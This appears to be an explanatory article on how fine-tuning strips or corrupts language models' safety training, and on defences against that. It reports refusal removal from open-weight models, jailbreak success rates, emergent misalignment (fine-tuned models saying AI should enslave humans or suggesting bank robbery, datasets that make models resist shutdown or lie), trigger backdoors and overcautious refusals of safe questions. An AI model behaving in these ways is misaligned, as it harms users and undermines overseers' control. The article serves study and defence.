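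But the altered model still fell short of the experts at debugging laboratory protocols, even though the team had built training data specifically for that skill. It also did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models, on every internal biology benchmark except one, where it scored a point higher. It did about as well as o3 on average on four outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, but worse in cybersecurity.

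OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company used these results to answer two questions. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful extra help to create known threats. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the company's altered versions had not reached that level. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. On most of the tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level.

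OpenAI's test was much stronger than counting refusals, but OpenAI ran it on its own model and also decided whether to release that model. The benchmarks are substitutes for real tasks, and nobody checked whether a novice could do more in a laboratory with the model's help. The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstated the risk added by OpenAI's model, because Wallace and colleagues gave the other models no extra training and so underestimated their worst case.

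The study also tested whether cutting biology text from the pretraining data had kept gpt-oss from learning the subject. OpenAI had filtered harmful content out of that data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. For comparison, the team removed the refusals of o4-mini, a model with similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. The two models did about equally well on biology, so halving the data had evidently not left gpt-oss ignorant of the subject. A developer therefore can't assume that some filtering makes a model safe once its refusals are gone.

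### More capable open-weight models

A reassuring result for one model is weak evidence about the next, because open-weight models have improved quickly. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, OpenAI's model from December 2025.

Even without alteration, GLM-5.2 never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks that involved building working attacks on a browser component, but its ability was limited. It earned 21.4% of the available points on the whole benchmark, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with its external safeguards switched off. CAISI did not test versions of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Z.ai published no safeguard results of its own.

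Its successor, GLM-5.3, followed in August. According to a news report by Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. CAISI had used its own version of the benchmark software to measure the earlier model's 21.4%, so the difference only roughly shows how much the model improved. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find security flaws and confirm that they are real, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5, at 84.5% to 83.8%.

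Anthropic then tested GLM-5.3 itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that when Anthropic removed the model's refusals, the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. In separate tests of ability, it built working attacks on known browser flaws in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

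Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which is a reason to read its warnings with some care. But Z.ai's own scores also show that the model is good at this work, and Fasano and colleagues cite a separate assessment in which CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

A 12% success rate is more serious in cybersecurity than in biology. An attacker can run an attempted exploit on a test machine and see at once whether it works. A failed laboratory procedure uses up materials and perhaps weeks of work, and it may not be obvious what went wrong. If every exploit attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one success 72% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because the model will fail to exploit some flaws however many attempts it makes.

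### Evidence of real harm

Removing a model's safety training leads to harm only if someone wants to cause harm, has a vulnerable target and, in many cases, has skills or materials that no model can supply. For example, a working attack on a known flaw does nothing to a computer whose owner has installed the fix. Any harm counts as an effect of the removal only if the person could not have got the same help elsewhere.

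On some tests, models comply with a substantial share of harmful requests even with their safety training intact. In a pilot test that Hadley reports, almost a third of responses gave meaningful help to someone preparing terrorist activity, despite the safeguards. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) reports that, on a different set of unsafe requests, unmodified open-weight models complied with an average of 19.2% and modified ones with substantially more. The effect of removing safety training is therefore the increase over the unmodified models' rate.

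There is little public evidence of harm from altered models. Blanco cites Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, who argues that by 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models.

The absence of a known wave of attacks slightly weakens the case that removing refusals is dangerous. If it had let thousands of amateurs launch serious attacks within weeks, someone would probably have noticed. A smaller effect would be much harder to see, because investigators often take months to trace an attack, and one planned with a model on a private machine leaves no record with the provider. The evidence rules out an immediate disaster, but not a steady increase in ordinary crime.

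There may also be benefits to weigh against the harm. Fasano and colleagues report that security teams with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can also help defenders.

### What the provider can still do

If a customer of a fine-tuning service removes a model's refusals, the provider can still act when it finds out later, because the model is on its computers. It can delete the model, close the account and review what the customer asked the model. It can also change its checks to block the same data in future, and run filters outside the model that block certain requests or answers however the weights have changed. A hosted model's developer can see who is using it and for what, as Hadley notes, though this only helps if someone looks.

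None of this works once the weights are public. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the provider permanently loses the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as people find weaknesses, control access and withdraw the model. AISI also says that this permanence benefits downstream developers, who get a base that the provider can't alter or retire. The charity in the earlier example would therefore not lose its starting model halfway through a two-year plan.

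A provider's last chance to act is therefore before it releases a model's weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI. The delay gave those partners a head start but did not limit what anyone could do with the weights afterwards.

Anthropic offers a model, Mythos, that Baptista and Chen describe as a version of Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, available only to vetted organisations. Anthropic can cut off a customer who misuses Mythos, but Z.ai cannot cut off someone who misuses an altered GLM-5.3. Whether providers should restrict access in this way is a separate question, because doing so also shuts out people with good reasons to use the models.

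### Models sold without refusals

Most people who want a model without refusals no longer have to remove the refusals themselves. Removing them used to take time and expertise, but it became much easier and more popular in 2026, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). *Uncensored AI in the Wild* examined 8,608 online repositories of models whose safety behaviour someone had modified. Stokel-Walker counts more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face alone that were labelled as having no safeguards in July 2026. The two counts used different methods, so they don't show whether the number is rising or falling.

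A Californian startup also markets altered versions of open-weight models as AI that won't turn requests down. In late August 2026 it launched one based on GLM-5.3, Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, for the technology site Gizmodo. Customers can use such models through a web browser, according to the trade publication SC Media, so they don't need technical skill or a powerful computer. The company says it wants to help security teams keep up with attackers by imitating them, but critics warn of misuse.

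The security argument has some merit. A team testing its own company's defences needs a model that will write a convincing phishing email, and an ordinary assistant may refuse. But a seller that doesn't check its customers can't know whether a buyer is testing defences or attacking someone. A seller that runs the model for its customers also has some of the control that the original provider gave up, because it could monitor them and close accounts, though it can choose not to.

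Hosting platforms also have some influence, but they have used it unevenly. Hugging Face's rules ban models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for cyberattacks, but a month later Stokel-Walker found other models with similar descriptions still available, some from the same uploader. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that the tool merely makes a model answer questions. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could do the work themselves but thinks offering the results to everyone is different. A takedown doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded, but it makes the model harder to find for people who wouldn't have put much effort into getting it.

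The labels are not always accurate. One uploader reports that its "unrestricted" model still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests. A model can also lose its refusals without being labelled as such, which matters to ordinary developers who choose a starting model from the same platform. If the charity downloads a popular copy of an assistant instead of the provider's original, it could start with a model that has no safety training left. The charity can guard against this by downloading from the provider's own account. Testing the model's refusals before training would also reveal the problem.

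## When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

A fine-tuned model can still refuse harmful requests but behave worse in other ways. Suppose the charity fine-tunes its drafting model on replies about boiler repairs, many of which give wrong advice. The charity should expect wrong advice about boilers, but the model might also start telling tenants who are short of rent to commit fraud, even though none of the examples mentioned money.

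Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where training on one narrow kind of flawed behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated matters, for instance by deceiving people or encouraging them to do harm. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) count a change only if the question and the harmful content both fall outside the subject of the training data and the model has not simply become less capable. The second condition separates emergent misalignment from forgetting. Emergent misalignment also differs from lost refusals, which matter when someone makes a harmful request, because a misaligned model can give a harmful answer to an innocent question. It can also occur without added bias, such as a skew against one group of tenants.

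### The insecure-code experiment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe the experiment that made the effect known, which they first published in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks.

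The team then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. An AI judge scored each answer for harm and coherence, and incoherent answers were left out. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model never did. These answers included claims that AI should enslave humans and recommendations of violence or crime. The rate was about 50% with GPT-4.1, a newer model.

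The 20% figure probably overstates how often an unrelated question would get a bad answer. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the team picked the eight questions because they had already shown interesting behaviour. On 48 questions the team had chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

In control experiments, neither training on secure code nor training a model to comply with harmful requests had a similar effect. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused harmful requests, so a test of refusals alone could have missed the problem.

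In the third control, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the users had explicitly asked for it, for purposes such as education. These models did not become broadly misaligned either, so learning to write insecure code can't be the whole cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the broad misalignment depends on the intent that the answers imply.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the request affects what an insecure answer implies about its writer. Suppose a model has learned from text by 99 helpful programmers for every malicious one. When asked for ordinary code, 5% of the helpful programmers and 80% of the malicious ones write something insecure. One insecure answer multiplies the odds that its writer is malicious by 16, from 1:99 to about 1:6. A second from the same writer raises them to about 2.6:1. But if the request was for insecure code, and both kinds of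 programmer supply it 90% of the time, an insecure answer leaves the odds unchanged.

Fine-tuning makes the target answer more likely given the prompt. It can do this by strengthening whatever the model learned from malicious writers, without carrying out the calculation explicitly. If the charity wants bad replies in its data, perhaps to train a model that spots them, it should probably state in the prompts that the replies are meant to be bad.

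### Which data and which models

The effect also occurs with training data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced it by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, while correct advice on the same subjects did not cause it. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), GPT-4o, after training on wrong advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank first when asked for ten quick ways to make money.

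Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and it is harder to spot. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health examples were wrong, but only when 75% of the code examples were. The team does not treat these figures as safe limits. AI models wrote all of these examples. With data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the starting model was already slightly misaligned. If 5% of the caseworkers' replies quote a rule that has since changed, the risk of broad misalignment in the charity's model is probably low.

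Attempts to repeat the insecure-code result have had mixed success. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open-weight models, using two random seeds for each. They compared each model with a version trained on secure code to control for the effect of fine-tuning itself. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned with both seeds. Three others did with one seed.

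Domingues and colleagues tested eight smaller models on 13 datasets, most of which had nothing to do with code. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. If r is the rate of a behaviour before training and r′ the rate after, the shift is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model now behaves badly every time. The table gives averages over the datasets, along with the change in general ability:

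| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception | Change in ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

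Model size did not predict the shift, but none of these models was large enough to test for a threshold at 200 billion weights. Small models shifted here, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found no consistent effect in theirs. The choice of data may explain the difference, since the insecure-code dataset produced essentially no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions when averaged over the eight models.

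The two newest models changed least, but it's too early to conclude that newer models are immune. Gemma-4-31B still shifted substantially on deception, by 0.425, which would take a model that was deceptive half the time to 71%. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the LoRA adapters changed the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers, which may have limited the training's effect. Each combination also had only one seed.

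For most developers, the more reassuring result is that training on good answers to the same prompts had almost no effect.

Researchers also disagree about how lasting the damage is. In OpenAI's test, 120 examples of secure code were enough to bring the insecure-code model back to 0% misaligned answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found quick recoveries, but traced them largely to a difference in length between the good and bad answers. Once the lengths matched, the models could switch between good and bad behaviour as the training data changed.

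### Persona directions

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. As a model processes text, its internal state at each layer is a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in space. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a program that describes each state as a combination of a few directions from a large set, here 2.1 million. They then looked for directions that became more active after training on bad advice.

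To test whether a direction v caused the misalignment, they replaced the internal state h with

h + αv

where α sets the size of the push. A positive α strengthens whatever the direction represents and a negative one weakens it. One direction stood out. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced them. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona".

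On this account, a model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of character, some of them more likely than others to give wrong advice about cars. Fine-tuning on such advice strengthens the directions that represent those characters, and these directions also affect the model's answers about everything else.

This doesn't explain why training teaches more than bad car advice. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that a model can learn to misbehave only on the training topic, but that the general solution reaches a lower loss and is more robust to disturbance. Their models learned the narrow behaviour only when they added a penalty to the training objective, which plain supervised fine-tuning doesn't include.

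Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue against the idea that narrow training gives a model a general evil persona. Before training, they measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle) between the model's internal state for each of 822 test prompts and its average state for the training prompts. After training on harmful data, the models gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. When the researchers instructed models to act evil instead of training them, the average correlation was −0.08, on a broader set of prompts. The −0.73 figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the harm in a single answer, because the team averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts.

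They also found that different data could produce different directions. In one Olmo model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%.

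OpenAI's steering tests are good evidence that a persona direction can cause misalignment in GPT-4o. The Olmo result is a reason not to rely on one direction to detect or repair every case.

### Traits in unrelated data

Emergent misalignment usually starts with data that an expert could recognise as flawed, but subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, can happen when the data looks harmless. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. Software discards any answer that contains anything other than numbers. A "student" model trains on the remaining numbers without seeing the instruction, and may then name cats as its favourite animal more often than before. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Cloud and colleagues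 found that misalignment could spread this way too.

The effect normally requires the teacher and student to share a starting model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can pass between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects.

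There is a mathematical reason why a shared starting model helps. Suppose both models start with weights θ and the teacher's training changes its weights by a small amount Δ. On prompts about numbers, the teacher's outputs change by about JΔ, where J is a matrix that records how much each output changes with each weight. If the student trains to match those outputs by minimising the squared error, its first update is ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this update and the teacher's change is

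Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²

which can't be negative. To a first approximation, then, copying the teacher's numbers can't move the student's weights away from the teacher's, and usually moves them closer. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee disappears. In the cat experiment the teacher has an instruction instead of changed weights, so the argument applies only loosely.

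Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It disappeared with full fine-tuning and was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks. It also depended on the standing instruction before each prompt. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals when this instruction was the same as in training, but in 12.9% without it. The rate before training was 8.9%.

That is limited comfort for the charity, because LoRA is the method a small organisation is most likely to use. Suppose the charity asks a copy of its starting model to write 2,000 practice replies and tells it to be firm about rent arrears. Even if the charity keeps only the replies about boilers, the model trained on them could still pick up some of that firmness. Using a different company's model to write the replies would reduce this risk.

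### Checking the data

Persona directions can help check data for problems that people can't see, and Lambert lists data screening among their uses. A developer can run the starting model over each example without training it and calculate h · v, which measures how far the internal state points along a direction such as dishonesty. If 40 of the charity's 2,000 replies scored far above the rest, a caseworker could read those 40 first. The calculation requires access to the model's internal states, which customers of fine-tuning services usually don't have.

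Wang and colleagues' results support a slightly different check, which is to measure how active the toxic persona direction is. It became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still gave no misaligned answers on the usual test. But they measured this after fine-tuning, so a developer would need to do a trial run first. Li and colleagues' distance can be calculated before training, but it predicts which prompts harmful data will affect, not whether the data is harmful.

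Reading the training examples is a weak check by itself. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search to find 6,575 small datasets that look fairly ordinary but change a model's behaviour in other situations. A model trained on one of these datasets, which contained everyday questions and answers, apologised repeatedly when users criticised it.

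The team showed 64 of these datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked which of eight behaviours each would cause. Many datasets caused several, so a random guess would be right half the time. The researchers were right 63% of the time and a leading AI model 86%. However, 67% of the datasets made models more likely to resist being shut down, so giving that answer every time would have beaten the researchers, and even the AI model's score is less impressive than it looks. When only the behaviour the search targeted counted as correct, the researchers scored 21% and the AI model 57%, against 12.5% for guessing.

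Because the team was looking for such datasets, these results don't show how common they are in ordinary work. Many of the changes were also small, and some did not reappear when the team repeated the training. But Ye and colleagues report an accidental case at Anthropic, where a business-skills dataset used to train Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest, which came to light only after its release.

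### Testing beyond the task

A test of the intended task can miss the change too. The model trained on insecure code had learned its task well, and its coding score would not have revealed what it wrote about enslaving humans. Similarly, the charity could check 300 drafts about boilers and learn nothing about the advice its model gives on debt.

A few general questions may not reveal a broad change in behaviour either. Domingues and colleagues found that models trained on some datasets scored zero for misalignment on the usual eight questions but showed shifts in deception or discrimination. Betley and colleagues got more misaligned answers when they formatted the questions like the training data. They also trained models that misbehaved only when the prompt contained a trigger, such as a certain word.

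The charity should therefore ask both the starting model and the fine-tuned one questions unrelated to the fine-tuning task, with some written as tenants' messages. If 6% of the fine-tuned model's answers were bad, someone who read 20 of them would have a 29% chance of seeing no bad ones. With 50 answers, that chance falls to about 5%.

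## Protecting safety training before, during and after fine-tuning

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accidental from malicious tampering, and a safeguard that works well against one can be useless against the other. A developer who might lose a model's refusals by accident has good reason to use a safeguard, but someone who wants the refusals gone will skip it, switch it off or train against it.

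Safeguards during and after fine-tuning also depend on whoever runs the training. On a fine-tuning service, the provider runs it, so customers can't opt out of the safeguards. When someone downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it themselves, the provider's only safeguards are those it put in place before release.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals adds no knowledge, so a provider can limit the damage by making sure the model never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by pretraining several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The strictest filter removed every training document that contained at least two terms linked to biological threats, about 8% of the total. A gentler filter used a small classifier to keep the harmless documents among these in the last stage of pretraining.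 Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The researchers tested the models on fairly harmless questions that stand in for dangerous biology. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the other options, the filtered ones did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no measurable loss of general ability. When the researchers then tried to train them on the missing subject, they resisted up to 10,000 updates on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what defences added after pretraining had withstood.

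Filtering also remained effective after harmless fine-tuning. The filtered models gained no dangerous knowledge when the team trained them on ordinary encyclopedia text. The same training quickly disabled circuit breaking, a defence that trains a model to scramble its internal states on harmful topics.

How much text the provider removes probably matters a great deal. OpenAI removed roughly half of several biology datasets, but gpt-oss still had some knowledge of biology. If a random half of the documents is removed, a fact that appeared in 200 of them still appears in about 100.

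Models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, which matters if a model can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out, though, that a person with the same search tool could often find the information without the model. Adding circuit breaking helped with this problem, but no combination of defences withstood the strongest attack the researchers tried. Filtering also seems to do little to prevent behaviour that needs no special knowledge, such as writing abuse or threatening letters.

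Filtering, then, makes a determined adversary's work harder, but the researchers accept that 10,000 updates is not many for someone who can already run a few hundred. They think good training data would be harder to get, and note that the stand-in datasets and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. Their models were small and fairly weak, so the result may not carry over to leading ones.

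Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, took a similar precaution with a very large model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Before releasing the weights, it removed cybersecurity data from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian news summary. The model scored 81% on the company's internal hacking test, against 90.5% for a version trained without the precaution. Its predecessor scored 33%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Removing the data therefore reduced the gain over the predecessor from 57.5 points to 48, or by about a sixth.

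One likely reason for the small effect is that Moonshot intervened only after pretraining. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as built on the same base as its predecessor and different mainly in its post-training. If so, the model started with whatever the base had already learned about hacking. General programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep, also helps with hacking. The 81% figure applies to the model as Moonshot trained it, and someone who fine-tuned it on cybersecurity data could probably recover some of the missing points.

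### Training weights to resist change

A provider can also try to make refusals harder to train away. Several methods simulate harmful fine-tuning during safety training and adjust the weights so that the simulated attack has less effect. Their developers have often reported that a model resists thousands of harmful updates. Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which outside testers found that the best defences withstood only several hundred.

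The Waterloo and FAR.AI test of 21 open-weight models included five with published defences. For each model and each of nine kinds of attack, software tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. An automated judge scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Every model's most harmful result scored above 0.74.

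One defence, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12. But the defended model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model, so few developers would want to start from it. Another defence, CRL, barely reduced the model's ability but made no difference against malicious training, after which the average score was 0.85 with or without it. It helped somewhat against accidental loss of safety from harmless fine-tuning, after which the defended model averaged 0.26 and the undefended one 0.35.

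The defences did better against weaker attacks. The team limited the attacker to a short training run in which 2% of the examples were harmful, and tuned each defence's settings against that attack. A defence called Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but lowered a pretrained Llama model's score only from 0.56 to 0.41. Under a full-strength attack, every defended model in this comparison scored at least 0.82.

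Hardened weights may therefore help a developer whose data contains a few bad examples, or a service that limits how long customers can train. They offer almost no protection against an adversary who has a copy of them. Hossain and colleagues did not test models that lack dangerous knowledge, so their results are not evidence against filtering such knowledge out of pretraining data.

### Screening the examples

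A fine-tuning service can check uploaded examples before training on them. An accurate check doesn't reduce task performance, but the provider has to inspect its customers' data, which may include trade secrets or, in the charity's case, details of tenants' illnesses and debts.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that three screening tools missed most of the 100 explicitly harmful examples from their experiment, flagging 4% to 17% of the requests and 17% to 27% of the answers. GPT-4, given a written policy and a scoring scale, flagged all 100, so better screening was already possible. But GPT-4 and the other tools missed the researchers' second set of examples, which contained nothing overtly harmful. The UK AI Security Institute has since found that determined customers can defeat checks on individual examples (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025, *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM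 finetuning APIs*).

False alarms are a problem too. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 uploads are malicious, and that a screen catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It then flags about 109 uploads, of which 100 are innocent. A charity's data is quite likely to be among them, because tenants write about violence, drugs and suicide. If the provider deletes those examples, the model won't learn from them how to answer the tenants who most need a careful reply.

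Screening does even less to prevent accidental damage to refusals. The charity's 2,000 replies would pass a perfect screen, and training on them could still weaken the model's refusals. A screen can help an honest customer find material that shouldn't be there, such as an abusive email pasted into the wrong file.

### Mixing in safety examples

A developer can also add harmful requests to the training data, with refusals as the target answers. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, added between 100 and 2,000 of these to 20,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca. They used pretrained models that had no safety training to lose. Adding about 3% safety examples was enough to make the answers substantially less harmful, and scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

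When its training data included 2,000 safety examples, the model wrongly treated more than half of 50 safe test questions like "Where can I shoot a photo?" as dangerous. A housing charity's model might likewise refuse to say how to kill mould. The benchmarks did not reveal the problem because they contain few questions that merely sound dangerous. The researchers suspect that the training data also had too few, so the charity could add some with helpful answers.

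The wording of the safety examples also mattered. Training on refusals of harmful questions ("How do I…?") carried over only partly to harmful instructions ("Write a guide to…"). Tenants and caseworkers will use both forms, so the charity's refusal examples should include both.

When a model already has safety training, mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data limits the loss but doesn't prevent it. Qi and colleagues added the same kind of safety data to the harmless Alpaca set and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the mixture. The harmfulness rate was 31.8% without safety examples, 21.8% with 250, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. The differences among the last three rates are within the noise of a 330-request test, so 250 examples did about as much as 1,000. The researchers say some damage remained because the provider's original safety training was more refined than a set of written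 refusals.

Mixing in safety examples also reduced the effect of deliberately harmful data. Adding 100 refusals to 100 harmful examples cut the harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, which was still about 13 times the rate before fine-tuning. A fine-tuning service can add safety examples to a customer's data whether or not the customer wants them, but someone training an open-weight model can leave them out.

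For the charity, 3% of 2,000 replies is about 60 refusals, which two caseworkers could write and check in a day or so. Mixing these refusals into the training data is therefore one of the easiest ways to protect against accidents, provided that the charity tests for needless refusals afterwards.

### Reweighting the examples: Antibody

A service can reduce the influence of examples that look harmful instead of adding new ones. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) combines this with a hardening step that the provider carries out before customers upload anything.

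The hardening step uses a set of harmful requests with harmful answers. Let L(θ) be the model's average loss on those answers when its weights are θ. The loss should be high, since a safe model finds harmful answers improbable. The provider also wants it to be flat, meaning that no small change to the weights would lower it much. Antibody measures this by

S(θ) = L(θ) − min L(φ)

where the minimum is over all weights φ within a small distance ρ of θ. Suppose the loss is 5.0 and the lowest value within that distance is 3.0. Then S is 2.0, and a few harmful examples can quickly make harmful answers more likely. If hardening moves the weights to a place where the lowest nearby value is 4.9, S falls to 0.1, and the same examples have a much weaker pull. The provider trains on refusals at the same time, because a model that already gave harmful answers could also have a flat loss.

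The second part of hardening prepares the model for drift. The software shifts the weights slightly in the direction that harmful training would move them, and trains the model to refuse with those shifted weights as well.

When the customer's data arrives, the service compares two probabilities for each example: that of the customer's target answer y and that of a standard refusal. The score of example i is

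rᵢ = log [P(yᵢ | xᵢ) / P(refusal | xᵢ)]

and its weight in the update is

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(rⱼ/τ)

where the sum runs over the examples in the batch and τ controls how sharply the weights differ.

Suppose a batch has four examples and τ equals 1. Three are replies about boilers, and the model assigns each one 20 times the probability of a refusal. The fourth is a harmful request with a harmful answer, to which the model assigns one-twentieth the probability of a refusal. The weights are in the ratio 20 : 20 : 20 : 0.05, so each boiler reply gets 0.333 and the harmful example gets 0.0008. In ordinary training each would get 0.25, so the harmful example has about a three-hundredth of its usual influence. The service recalculates the weights for every batch. As the model learns the charity's style, the charity's replies become more probable and their scores rise. The preparation for drift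 keeps refusals probable on harmful requests, so the harmful examples keep their low scores.

Nguyen and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with 1,000 examples, 800 of them school maths problems and 200 harmful. They added one component at a time:

| Method | Harmful answers | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.94% | 10.90% |
| + flat loss on harmful answers | 13.02% | 16.00% |
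| + weighted examples | 4.44% | 13.83% |
| + preparation for drift | 1.24% | 15.07% |

The weighting step lowered accuracy by about two points, but the complete method still beat ordinary fine-tuning on both the maths task and safety.

The protection was weaker on general instructions, which are closer to the charity's drafting task. On this data, the share of harmful answers fell from 39.48% to 24.18%, and the task score fell from 61.43% to 58.10%. This was a single run with 100 passes over the data instead of 20, so the type of data may not be the only reason for the weaker protection. Harmful answers also rose markedly once the learning rate was ten times the usual one, though a service can set the learning rate itself.

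These experiments show less about accidental damage. When the maths data contained no harmful examples, only 2.05% of answers were harmful after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.95% after Antibody, so there was little damage to prevent. The weighting can also detect only examples that the model would tend to refuse. It would give full weight to harmless replies that make the model less likely to refuse, and might give too little to a caseworker's careful answer about self-harm.

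### Limiting where the updates go

Other methods restrict the direction of the changes. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, first identify the few directions in a model's internal states that are most closely tied to refusing. They then leave the original weights frozen and train small modules that edit the internal states as the model runs. The training objective adds a penalty of

‖Pδ‖²

where δ is the edit and P keeps only the part of it that lies along the refusal directions. If there is one refusal direction and an edit moves the state by 3 along it and 4 at right angles to it, the penalty is 9. An edit of 0 and 5 is just as large but has no penalty. The model can therefore learn the new task freely in directions that don't affect refusals.

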